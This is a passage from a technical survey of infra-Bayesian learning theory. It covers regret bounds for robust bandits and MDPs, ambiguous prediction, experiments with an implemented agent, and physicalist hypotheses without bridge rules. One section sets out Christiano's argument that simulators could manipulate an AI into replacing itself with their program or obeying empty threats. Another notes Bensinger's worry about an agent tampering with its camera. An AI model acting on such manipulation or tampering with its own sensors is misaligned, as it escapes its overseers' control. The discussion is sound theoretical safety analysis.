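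Suppose the agent has an estimate M̄ of the outcomes of each action and picks its next action at random with probabilities *p*. Some hypotheses, called near-mimics here, predict nearly the same outcomes as M̄ for the actions the agent is likely to take. The agent's observations will not soon refute them, so it needs to do well in case one of them is true. A hypothesis is a near-mimic if its expected squared Hellinger distance from M̄ is at most ε². The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is the largest regret among the near-mimics when *p* is chosen to minimize that regret.

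Appel and Kosoy make three changes for hypotheses that are sets:

- The distance now runs in one direction only. An estimate has distance 0 from any credal set that contains it. For example, an estimate of 0.65 for the probability of a 1 has distance 0 from the hypothesis "between 0.6 and 0.8", because a true probability of 0.65 would never refute that hypothesis.
- Regret becomes the difference between the reward that the hypothesis guarantees for its best action and the reward that the agent can expect according to its estimate.
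- The cut-off becomes gradual. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half its regret.

Write f^M(a) for the guaranteed reward of action *a* under hypothesis M, and D² for the squared distance. The resulting "fuzzy" coefficient is

dec_ε(M̄) = min_p max_w { E[max f^M − f^M̄(a)] : E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² }.

Here *w* gives each hypothesis a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and both expectations are weighted sums over hypotheses and actions.

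Suppose there are two arms, each of which either wins (1) or loses (0), and the agent estimates that both win half the time. The first hypothesis is that arm 1 wins at least 90% of the time, and the second is that arm 2 does. Each matches the estimate for the other arm. If the agent only chooses arm 1, it learns nothing about whether the second hypothesis is true, and the coefficient is the full 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose it chooses each arm half the time. The squared Hellinger distance between winning chances of 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.106, so each hypothesis has an expected squared distance of 0.053. With ε² = 0.001, the total weight on the two hypotheses can be at most 0.001/0.053 ≈ 0.019, and the coefficient falls to 0.4 × 0.019 ≈ 0.008. According to the estimate, the agent wins just as often when it tries both arms, and doing so would soon show it if either hypothesis were false.

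The agent's algorithm, "Estimations to Decisions", computes an estimate in each round, chooses the probabilities *p* that minimise the coefficient, and discards hypotheses whose accumulated distance from the estimates grows too large. With probability at least 1 − δ, suppose that the total squared distance from a true hypothesis stays below β, and that the estimates overstate the rewards by at most α in total. Then the regret over *T* rounds is at most

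2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where dec_ε is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate.

The term α is new. If a hypothesis is a single distribution, accurate estimates can't stay too optimistic for long. But suppose that under a true hypothesis an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and its actual reward is 0.8. The agent can keep estimating 0.9, which is too high but never conflicts with the hypothesis.

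Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates stray from it. A "pessimist" makes money if rewards turn out lower than the market's estimates. The algorithm sets the estimates so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. A bettor who kept profiting would end up with more than all the money in the market, so neither error can persist. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). With a million hypotheses and δ = 1%, the total squared distance stays below about 19, however many rounds there are. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves for single distributions.

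Appel and Kosoy also prove lower bounds, though these don't match the upper bounds. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε and the estimation errors are small, the best achievable regret lies between roughly *T*^(1/2) and *T*^(3/4). The bounds are still close enough to separate the learnable classes from the others. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and a good enough estimator exists, the class is learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class at that rate.

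### Linear bandits and robust decision processes

For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, with finitely many actions and outcomes, the new method gives a regret of order D_Z (1/S + 1) R √(D_W T). The regret now grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis space, as in the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits, instead of with its square.

The second application is closer to reinforcement learning. An agent goes through *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in an environment with *S* states and *A* actions (here *S* no longer stands for the sine). Each hypothesis is a robust MDP whose credal sets cover the reward as well as the next state. Most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs assumes that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real transition probabilities lie within a fixed distance of the simulated ones. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns without a simulator, from the real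 environment, where nature's choices can change at every step and depend on what the agent did before.

To fit this into their framework, Appel and Kosoy treat a whole policy for one episode as a single "action" and the resulting history as its outcome. A hypothesis then has the same form as a law, assigning each policy a credal set over histories.

The class of all robust MDPs is too large for the estimator, so each hypothesis is replaced with a weaker one. The replacement recommends one action for each state and time step. For that action, it keeps only the inequality that the expected reward plus a value assigned to the next state is at least a certain amount. It allows any outcome for the other actions. If the original hypothesis is true, so is a suitable replacement, and an agent with low regret for the replacement also has low regret for the original. Inequalities cause no problem here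 because the bound depends on the numbers of states and actions, which are finite, whereas Kosoy's discouraging example has infinitely many arms.

The regret is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, if rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is about 1. The best earlier bound, on the same scale, grows like H(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, an agent needs about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

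This algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can reach the same √T rate. Appel and Kosoy cite an efficient algorithm that reaches this rate in zero-sum games, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, and there are no moves to see when the "opponent" stands for Knightian uncertainty. The 2026 agent of Aryal and colleagues has been implemented, but the evidence for its worst-case performance comes from experiments.

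The episodic result covers only a special case of reinforcement learning. It assumes that the agent observes the state directly, that there are few enough states to list, and that every episode ends after a known number of steps. In the general case, the agent learns over a single long run in a world that it only partly observes and that may have too many states to list.

### Predictions that name several possibilities

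Regret counts only reward, so an agent can have low regret without learning everything that a true hypothesis implies. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a prediction problem with a stricter test. In each round the learner sees an input, names a set of possible labels, and then sees one actual label. Each hypothesis gives a set of permitted labels for every input. If α is the learner's set, *y* the actual label and h*(x) the set that the true hypothesis permits, the prediction is correct only if

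y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if it leaves out the label that occurs, and an underconfidence mistake if it includes a label that the true hypothesis forbids. It therefore can't avoid mistakes by always naming every label. In one of Kosoy's examples, the learner predicts the next character of a file without knowing its format. If the file is a Python program that begins with "2=", the next character has to be another "=", so the learner should name only that character. After "2==", many characters are possible, and the learner may name several of them.

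With finitely many labels, the number of mistakes in *N* rounds can only stay below a constant, grow like √N (up to logarithmic factors), or reach *N*, depending on the class of hypotheses. In the classical problem, where every input has a single correct label, only the first and last cases are possible.

One class in the new category has whole numbers as inputs and 0 and 1 as labels. Both labels are possible for every input except one unknown number *k*, whose label is always 1. A learner that always names both labels is wrong whenever *k* comes up, and it gets no sign of its mistake, because a 1 is possible for every input. A learner can instead name both labels the first *m* times it sees an input, and only 1 after that if no 0 has appeared with that input. It is then underconfident only on *k*, at most *m* times. It is overconfident at most once for each input that comes up more than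 *m* times, so at most N/m times in N rounds. With *m* = √N, the total is at most 2√N, or 200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Kosoy proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than about √N mistakes. Random choices can reduce the number by at most a constant factor.

The problem is difficult because some mistakes produce no evidence. The same is true of an older problem called "apple tasting", in which a learner sorts good apples from bad ones and finds out whether it was right only about the apples it tastes. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same minimum number of mistakes.

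Kosoy gives two algorithms. The first achieves the smallest possible worst-case number of mistakes by working out in each round how many more mistakes could follow from each prediction. The second achieves the √N rate by a weighted vote, in which a hypothesis gains weight each time the learner names a label that the hypothesis forbids. She doesn't analyse the running time of either, but the first must evaluate every possible set of labels against all the remaining hypotheses in each round, which is unlikely to be practical for large classes.

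This problem is in one respect further from reinforcement learning than the bandits are, because the predictions do not affect what happens next. The mistake bounds also assume that one of the set-valued hypotheses permits every label that occurs. This assumption is weaker than classical realizability, but Kosoy's first attempts to drop it suggest that the standard methods fail without it.

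## Experiments with an implemented infra-Bayesian agent

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, so a program can't store them all. For their 2026 agent, Aryal and colleagues keep only the a-measures that can be the worst case for some reward function. They discard an a-measure if another one never gives a higher value. They also discard any a-measure that is an average of others, because its value can't be lower than the lowest of theirs. This leaves the corner points of the set.

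Simple problems have only a few corners. Suppose an agent knows only that one slot machine wins between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%. The possible pairs of probabilities form a square, and its four corners are enough to find the worst case for any bet on the next round. The infra-Bayesian update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the agent only has to update the corners it has stored.

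A hypothesis without Knightian uncertainty is a single a-measure. For a Knightian union of several hypotheses, the program puts all their a-measures in one list. A weighted mixture can take more memory, because the program stores a weighted average for every way of picking one corner from each hypothesis. With ten hypotheses of two corners each, the union has at most 20 a-measures, but the mixture has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

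Each a-measure also contains a probability distribution over infinite histories, and the program has to store this distribution in compressed form. For bandits whose arms have fixed winning chances, the agent counts how often it has pulled each arm and how often it won. Suppose it gives equal weight to winning chances of 0.3 and 0.7 for an arm, then wins 7 out of 10 pulls. This result is about 30 times as probable with a chance of 0.7 as with 0.3, so the weight of 0.7 rises to about 97%. The counts are enough to apply Bayes' rule here, but they don't record the order of the wins, so this version of the agent can't represent a partial pattern such as "every odd-numbered bit is 0".

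In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a finite list, including some that choose between actions at random. It picks the best policy and draws an action from it. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so that a simulated predictor can respond to the policy itself.

### Two bandit problems

The first experiment checks the program against a known answer. An agent with only one a-measure has no worst case to look for, so it should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues gave this agent and a Bayesian agent the same list of possible winning chances, with equal weights, and ran them on four two-armed bandits. With the same random seeds, the agents' choices and regret were identical. This is good evidence that the code works in the Bayesian case, but it doesn't test infra-Bayesianism, because the formulas already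 imply that the two agents agree.

The second experiment uses the two slot machines above. The winning chances can change before every round, for unknown and possibly hostile reasons, so past results don't help predict the next round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the two guarantees, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second machine.

Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that the truth lies at one particular corner of the square. The second arm is better at three of the four corners, so only the agent that is certain of (0.7, 0.4) pulls the first arm. That agent does worst if the truth is (0.3, 0.8), where it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm and does worst at (0.7, 0.4), where it loses 0.3 per round. The claim that it has lower worst-case regret is based on this difference. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian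 with a uniform prior over the square would also pull the second arm, but they argue that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

Maximin doesn't minimise the regret used in this comparison. Suppose an agent pulls the first arm with probability 3/8 each round, and the environment can't predict its choices. Its average loss per round is at most 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875 if the first arm is better, and at most 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 if the second is. This is less than the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.3.

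An agent that always pulls the second arm has no regret against the infra-Bayesian benchmark, which is the best available guarantee of 0.4 per round. Its regret against the better arm can grow by 0.3 every round forever, because it would not switch even if the first arm kept winning. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of winning when the agent pulls it. But the experiment does not include any algorithms for adversarial bandits, which already deal with this threat. They would approach the guarantee of 0.4 in a long game and also benefit if the first arm kept winning.

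### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

In the third experiment, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but not the action itself. If its accuracy is α, between 0.5 and 1, it predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with α = 0.5 is tossing a fair coin. The opaque box is worth 10*q* on average, and the agent gets another $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

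10q + (1 − p) = (11 − 10α) + p(20α − 11).

The expected payoff rises with *p* if 20α is greater than 11, so the agent should always take one box if the accuracy α is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. At an accuracy of 0.8, one-boxing earns an average of $8 and two-boxing earns $3. With the traditional prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5005.

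In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy. But the program supplies the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent has nothing to learn and no need to consider a worst case. Any agent that compared whole policies by their expected reward would make the same calculation. The repeated version of the problem in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* would have given the agent something to learn.

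Aryal and colleagues say in their abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents". It does outperform a causal agent, but an evidential agent also takes one box, as they acknowledge later in the paper. The evidential agent values one box at 10α and both boxes at 11 − 10α, so its threshold is the same as the infra-Bayesian agent's. They object that evidential decision theory gets the causal structure wrong and can fail in similar problems. They could have tested this on XOR blackmail, where infra-Bayesian and evidential agents act differently.

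They also report, without figures, that the agent behaves optimally in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, both of which they credit to Bell and colleagues. Some of these problems require a random choice, which the agent can make because its list includes random policies. Kosoy and Appel's restriction to deterministic policies would have excluded such policies.

### The trap bandit

Only the fourth experiment gives the agent both Knightian uncertainty and something to learn. One arm wins 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the arm that wins more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points.

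All the agents start with equal weights on the two arrangements of the arms. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about this. A greedy Bayesian always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. A Bayesian that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis.

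| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
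| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true world. The figures imply that each run lasts 100 rounds and that the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 corresponds to 100 pulls. In a risky world, a regret of 960 over 100 pulls is 9.6 per pull, which matches a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, since 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6.

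The infra-Bayesian agent plans for a risky world, because that is the worse case whichever arm it pulls, so it looks for the arm that wins *less* often. It treats each win as evidence that it is on the trapped arm, and each failure to win as evidence that it is not. In mostly risky worlds, it therefore pulls the trapped arm only once in the median run. A greedy Bayesian that correctly puts the risk at 99% does the same and gets identical results.

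A greedy Bayesian agent that puts the risk at 1% looks for the arm that wins more often and typically stays with it until a catastrophe reveals the trap. With a 1% risk per pull, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the reported rate of 0.65. Regret counts expected losses instead of actual ones, so it is highest in the runs where no catastrophe happened and the agent kept pulling the trapped arm to the end.

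This Bayesian behaves so badly only if it gives a very low prior probability to the world being risky. If that probability is *r*, it values the arm that wins more often at 0.7 − 10*r*, which is above 0.3 only if *r* is less than 4%. A Bayesian that knew nothing about the risk and set *r* at 50% would avoid the trapped arm much as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it a median regret of 39.6, which means that it pulls the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds, while the greedy Bayesian pulls it once. The infra-Bayesian agent has little chance of finding out that the world is safe, because it avoids the only arm that could show this. If we take the medians as typical, it loses about 39 points more than the optimistic greedy Bayesian in a safe world and 600 points less in a risky one, so its caution reduces average losses if more than about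 6% of worlds are risky.

The trap is also milder than the traps that make a class of hypotheses unlearnable, because an agent that suffers a catastrophe loses 1,000 points but can still pull either arm in the next round.

### Whether the agent outperforms classical ones

The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which is that infra-Bayesian agents "outperform classical RL for worst-case robustness". The agent avoids the heavy losses of a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and does so without a prior over safe and risky worlds. None of the experiments shows it doing better than a greedy Bayesian with a correct or uniform prior.

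The designer also still has to choose the set of possible worlds. If nobody thought of the trap, the set would contain only safe worlds, and the infra-Bayesian agent would pull the trapped arm. A designer who did think of it could have given a Bayesian agent a 10% prior for risky worlds, which would have been enough to make it cautious. The infra-Bayesian approach has an advantage if the designer can list the dangers but has no idea how likely they are. Even then, the advantage has to be worth the reward the agent gives up when the dangers don't exist.

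The experiments barely test the update rule, the theory's most distinctive part. In the first experiment the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, in the second the agent's choice never depends on past results, and in the third the agent has nothing to update. The trap bandit requires the agent to update more than one a-measure, but Aryal and colleagues don't compare their agent with one that conditions each distribution separately. A simulation of Ellsberg's urn would test the rule more directly, because the two methods lead to different bets there.

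All four problems are "stateless", meaning that an action does not change the situation the agent faces in later rounds. The program handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret grows linearly with time. This growth rate cannot be compared directly with the √N rate of Kosoy's bandit algorithm, because she uses a different benchmark.

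It remains open how to extend the program to continuous states, large classes of hypotheses, or function approximation, in which a system such as a neural network estimates values too numerous to list. Aryal and colleagues also want the agent to plan over several steps under Knightian uncertainty, and say some of the follow-up work has begun. The update rule would matter more in such planning, because the agent would have to keep to a plan as new observations came in.

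## Bridge rules and the physicalist hypotheses that do without them

All the agents so far have been Cartesian agents, which are separate from their environment and connected to it only by actions and observations. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera image. The laws of physics can't predict these by themselves. They describe particles and fields and give no object a special role, so they don't determine which object is the agent's camera. An agent that knew all of physics and the exact state of the universe would still need a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations, and the agent's actions into physical events, such as currents in the motors of a robot arm.

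An agent can't tell from observations alone where physics ends and the bridge rule begins. Suppose it sees red and blue alternate every two seconds. The world might contain a lamp that changes colour every two seconds, with a simple bridge rule from the lamp to what the agent sees. Or the lamp might never change, and the bridge rule might specify when the agent sees each colour. With a long enough bridge rule, even a universe consisting of a single stone fits any observations. The agent therefore has to judge the simplicity of the physics and the bridge rule together.

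Kosoy told AXRP that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) coined the name "naturalized induction" for the problem of designing an AI without this boundary between agent and environment. She and Appel propose infra-Bayesian physicalism as a solution and motivate it with five complaints about Cartesian agents.

### Longer hypotheses and slower learning

The first objection to bridge rules is their length. Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics, and in a simplicity prior like AIXI's, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. On AXRP, Kosoy argued that this undermines the reason for using such a prior. Physicists prefer simple theories because the fundamental laws seem to be simple, but a Cartesian agent has to learn the laws plus a bridge rule, and the combination isn't simple. The agent also has little reason at first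 to think it is a robot rather than a clump of dust in outer space, since the bridge rule for the dust is about as long as the one for the robot.

One reply is that Solomonoff induction would learn the bridge rule after few errors. The logarithmic bound on Bayesian prediction implies that a 1,000-bit bridge rule adds at most 1,000 bits to the bound on the agent's total loss, however long the agent runs. That is a tenth of the bits in a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels.

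Kosoy and Appel answer that the disadvantage can be much larger for practical learners. A password of *n* binary digits, like the combination lock in the discussion of regret, takes only *n* bits to describe but on the order of 2ⁿ tries to find. Longer hypotheses can also take more computing time, because the learner has more candidates to test.

They also point out that the last few errors may matter most. After the agent has eliminated the hypotheses that predict badly, the remaining ones agree on nearly everything, so evidence that distinguishes them can arrive slowly. The bound limits the agent's total logarithmic loss but still allows a single disastrous mistake.

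The password example shows that a long hypothesis can be hard to learn, but it proves less than it seems to, because a wrong password reveals almost nothing, whereas every camera image contains evidence about how the camera is connected to the world. The point about rare errors is stronger, and the next complaints are examples of it.

### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. The agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) doubles. A physicist would dismiss this. But a Cartesian agent's hypothesis already describes the pixels, so adding the condition "all pixels are black" makes the hypothesis only slightly longer.

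If the extra clause takes 20 bits, for example, the strange hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. If the clause had to describe the camera in terms of particles, which might take 10,000 bits, the strange hypothesis's relative weight would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the pixels first go black, so observations before then can't change this ratio.

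A millionth is still a small weight, and the agent can refute the hypothesis by covering its camera once. But many other strange things could happen when the pixels go black, and many other events are simple to describe in terms of pixels. The agent has to give some weight to each combination it hasn't yet tested, and some tests might be dangerous.

### Existence as evidence

The third complaint is that a Cartesian agent can't count its own existence as evidence. Suppose one theory gives a probability of 1/2 that the universe contains such an agent, another gives 1/1,000, and both predict the same observations for any such agent that exists. The agent's existence seems to favour the first theory by a factor of 500. But a Cartesian hypothesis only assigns probabilities to what the agent observes, given that the agent exists, so the two theories keep their original weights.

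Kosoy and Appel's example is evolution, which explains why we exist and also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. On AXRP, Kosoy called Cartesian agents "ontologically incapable" of reasoning about their origins. That goes too far, because a hypothesis made of physics and a bridge rule can describe a universe much older than the agent. A Cartesian agent could learn from fossils and bacteria that evolution happens, but it couldn't favor the theory for explaining the agent's own existence.

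### Simulations with simpler bridge rules

The fourth complaint builds on an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As Kosoy explained it on AXRP, intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate our AI and everything it observes, and write the results into something easy to locate in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI then has two explanations for its observations. It could be in our universe, with a long bridge rule for its camera, or in the simulation, with a short bridge rule for the spins.

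If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the AI considers it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. Both explanations fit everything the AI has seen, so more observations of the same kind don't help it tell them apart. The simulators can then make the two explanations' predictions diverge whenever they choose. In the simulation, for example, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. When the wonderful thing fails to happen in our universe, the simulation hypothesis is refuted, but the AI has already replaced itself. The simulators can also threaten a disaster if the AI ever disobeys. An AI that always obeys never finds out that the threat was empty, much like AIXI with a "dogmatic" prior.

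Kosoy admitted that this sounds absurd, but said it becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument assumes a lot about the simulators, who must work out what our AI will observe and have enough computing power to simulate it. The simulation hypothesis must also describe their universe and where to find the output. The 100 bits are only an illustration, but the prior is so sensitive to length that the AI would be convinced even if the simulation hypothesis were only modestly shorter.

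### Values in an outdated physics

The fifth complaint concerns goals. The simplest Cartesian agent gets its reward from its observations, so it cares about seeing diamonds, not whether they exist. A designer could instead define the reward in terms of the physical world. But a definition that refers to atoms no longer applies directly once the agent replaces its theory of atoms with one of quantum fields. AI safety researchers call this an "ontological crisis".

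Each new theory could come with a translation into the old terms, but Kosoy and Appel object that this translation is another bridge rule, with the same problems. For example, once a hypothesis includes a description of paperclips in terms of quantum fields, adding that the fine-structure constant doubles if all paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex.

Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, raises a related worry about a Cartesian agent that wants real paperclips. The agent might believe that tampering with its camera gives it a godlike power to create paperclips, when the tampering only changes what it sees.

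### Whether a Cartesian agent could correct itself

In the comments on Bensinger's post, one reader doubted that the distinction was fundamental, because a Cartesian agent can predict that a falling anvil would end its rewards even if it has no concept of its own death. Bensinger replied that an agent needs to know much more about the physical conditions for its computations than when they will stop. The reader answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn a model of itself if this improved its predictions, as long as it didn't destroy itself in the process. The reader added that humans start out as intuitive dualists and many change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in the same discussion that such a model is central to any AI that modifies itself safely.

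Kosoy told AXRP that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no finite code describes it. But an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own program there and use that to state the hypothesis. This would lessen some of the problems, but Kosoy thinks we would still need the theory of physicalism to analyse what such an agent ends up believing.

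### Computational universes and physical states

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world, including the agent, from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in this world where that code runs. If the code runs there on a certain history, the agent can expect to experience that history. The hypothesis must therefore describe computations as well as physics.

For the computations, Kosoy and Appel fix a finite set of programs R and a finite set of possible outputs Σ. A computational universe assigns one output to every program, and the set of all such assignments is

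Γ = Σ^R.

With three programs that output 0 or 1, Γ contains 2³ = 8 universes. At most one universe is right about all three programs, and the others contain mathematical errors. In one of them, for example, a program that tests whether 91 is prime might answer "yes", although 91 = 7 × 13. The agent needs these false universes because it can't run every program, and so doesn't know which universe is right.

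Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy said on AXRP that she and Appel worried about this at first, then realised it was harmless. Every computational universe still assigns an output to such a program, but because the program never finishes, no observation can contradict that output.

R also includes the agent's program, once for each history it could receive as input. The output for each history is the agent's next action, so each computational universe contains a complete policy for the agent.

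Each hypothesis describes the physics with its own finite set Φ of physical states, where a state can be an entire history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, another in terms of atoms, and a third in terms of quantum fields. None of them has to include cameras or pixels.

The hypothesis is a joint belief Θ about Γ and Φ. It has to link the two, because otherwise the physical world would contain no information about any program. For instance, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen depends on the program's output. An agent that doesn't know the output is also uncertain about the number, but it knows that the two match.

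### Losses and ultracontributions

Kosoy and Appel, like Gelb, use losses instead of rewards for this theory, so the agent minimises its highest expected loss. If the reward is 1 minus the loss, this rule chooses the same policy as maximin.

The belief Θ is an ultracontribution, which is Kosoy and Appel's name for what Gelb calls a supracontribution: a closed convex set of contributions θ that also contains all smaller ones. The value of a loss function *f* is

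Θ(f) = max { Σ θ(x) f(x) : θ ∈ Θ }.

Smaller contributions never give a higher expected loss, so including them doesn't change this value. If at least one member adds up to exactly 1, the set is an ultradistribution. A physicalist hypothesis is an ultradistribution on Γ × Φ, the set of all pairs of a computational universe and a physical state.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that is either dark or lit. Γ and Φ then have two members each. A dark screen has a loss of 1 and a lit screen a loss of 0. These losses are only for showing the arithmetic, because physicalist agents don't attach losses to physical states. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output and considers three hypotheses.

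| Hypothesis | Chance of a dark screen if output is 0 | Chance of a dark screen if output is 1 | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the output (lit for 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The screen shows the output, with 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The screen has no connection to the program | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second hypothesis, let *q* be the probability that the output is 0. The four pairs then have the following probabilities.

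| | Dark | Lit |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9*q* | 0.1*q* |
| Output 1 | 0.1(1 − *q*) | 0.9(1 − *q*) |

Θ contains this distribution for every *q* from 0 to 1, together with all smaller contributions. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1.

To work out what would happen if the output were 1, the agent keeps only the contributions that are zero on both pairs with output 0. The highest expected loss among these is 0.1, compared with 0.9 if the output were 0. So if the program is the agent's own decision, the agent should output 1.

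This calculation fails if the agent assigns a definite probability to its own decision. Suppose it is 99% sure that it will output 1, so *q* = 0.01. Setting the other pairs to zero leaves a total probability of 0.01 for output 0 and 0.99 for output 1. The expected losses are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 respectively, so output 0 looks better, although it is nine times as likely to leave the screen dark. An unlikely choice looks good just because most of its probability is missing. This is the same mistake as in the cosmic-ray example, and Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own output prevents it.

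### Has the bridge rule disappeared?

A commenter on another of Bensinger's posts argued that one shouldn't try to get rid of bridge rules, because describing a physical layer is a powerful idea and anyone who does so has to connect that layer to their perceptions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism still makes this connection, but it replaces the separate bridge rule in each hypothesis with one general method, the bridge transform, which works out which programs a physical world runs.

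But the hypothesis still has to describe how programs and physical states are linked, which could also take many bits. If it needed a special clause to link the agent's program to a particular computer, that clause would itself be a bridge rule. Ideally, mathematics would supply the link. Suppose one program calculates how the physical world develops, including the robot's processor. If the processor is running the agent's code, this program must compute the same action as the agent's own program. A belief consistent with this fact connects the agent to the world without mentioning cameras or motors.

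The towel hypothesis then becomes much less likely. To change physics when the agent sees black, a hypothesis must describe either the camera or the agent's program. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this lengthens the hypothesis by about the length of the agent's source code. For a one-megabyte program, that is up to eight million bits, compared with the 20 bits assumed earlier. Simulators can still try to deceive a physicalist agent, but they no longer benefit from a shorter bridge rule, so Kosoy and Appel expect that simulation hypotheses will not be overwhelmingly probable.

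These advantages remain conjectures. Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that the original article did not define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses or prove any bounds on the losses of physicalist agents. Without such a prior, nobody can calculate how many bits the change saves.

### Value attaches to computations

Physicalist hypotheses share the same Γ but can each have a different Φ, so a loss function defined on physical states would have to change with every new theory. Kosoy and Appel therefore adopt the computationalist premise that what matters to an agent is which computations the universe runs and what they output, not the physical states that run them. An agent that cares about someone's suffering cares about a computation that represents this person, whether or not it can see her. Two agents with different sensors can also have the same loss function, which makes it easier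 to state what it means for an AI to share a human's goals.

When Filan asked about the consequences of this view, Kosoy agreed that "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan imagined a quantum universe containing a simulation of classical physics, and a classical universe containing a simulation of quantum physics. If both universes run the same computations, a physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other. It also can't want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum. Kosoy said that one can find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the puzzle of whether we live in a simulation.

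The premise is easier to accept for minds than for objects. Many people would agree that a perfect simulation of a person in pain matters as much as the original. But someone who wants paperclips to hold papers together has no use for simulated ones, whereas a physicalist paperclip maximiser values real and simulated paperclips equally. A defender could reply that paperclips matter only because of what they do for people, and that people are computations. Kosoy and Appel similarly suggest that most of what humans value concerns people and their interactions.

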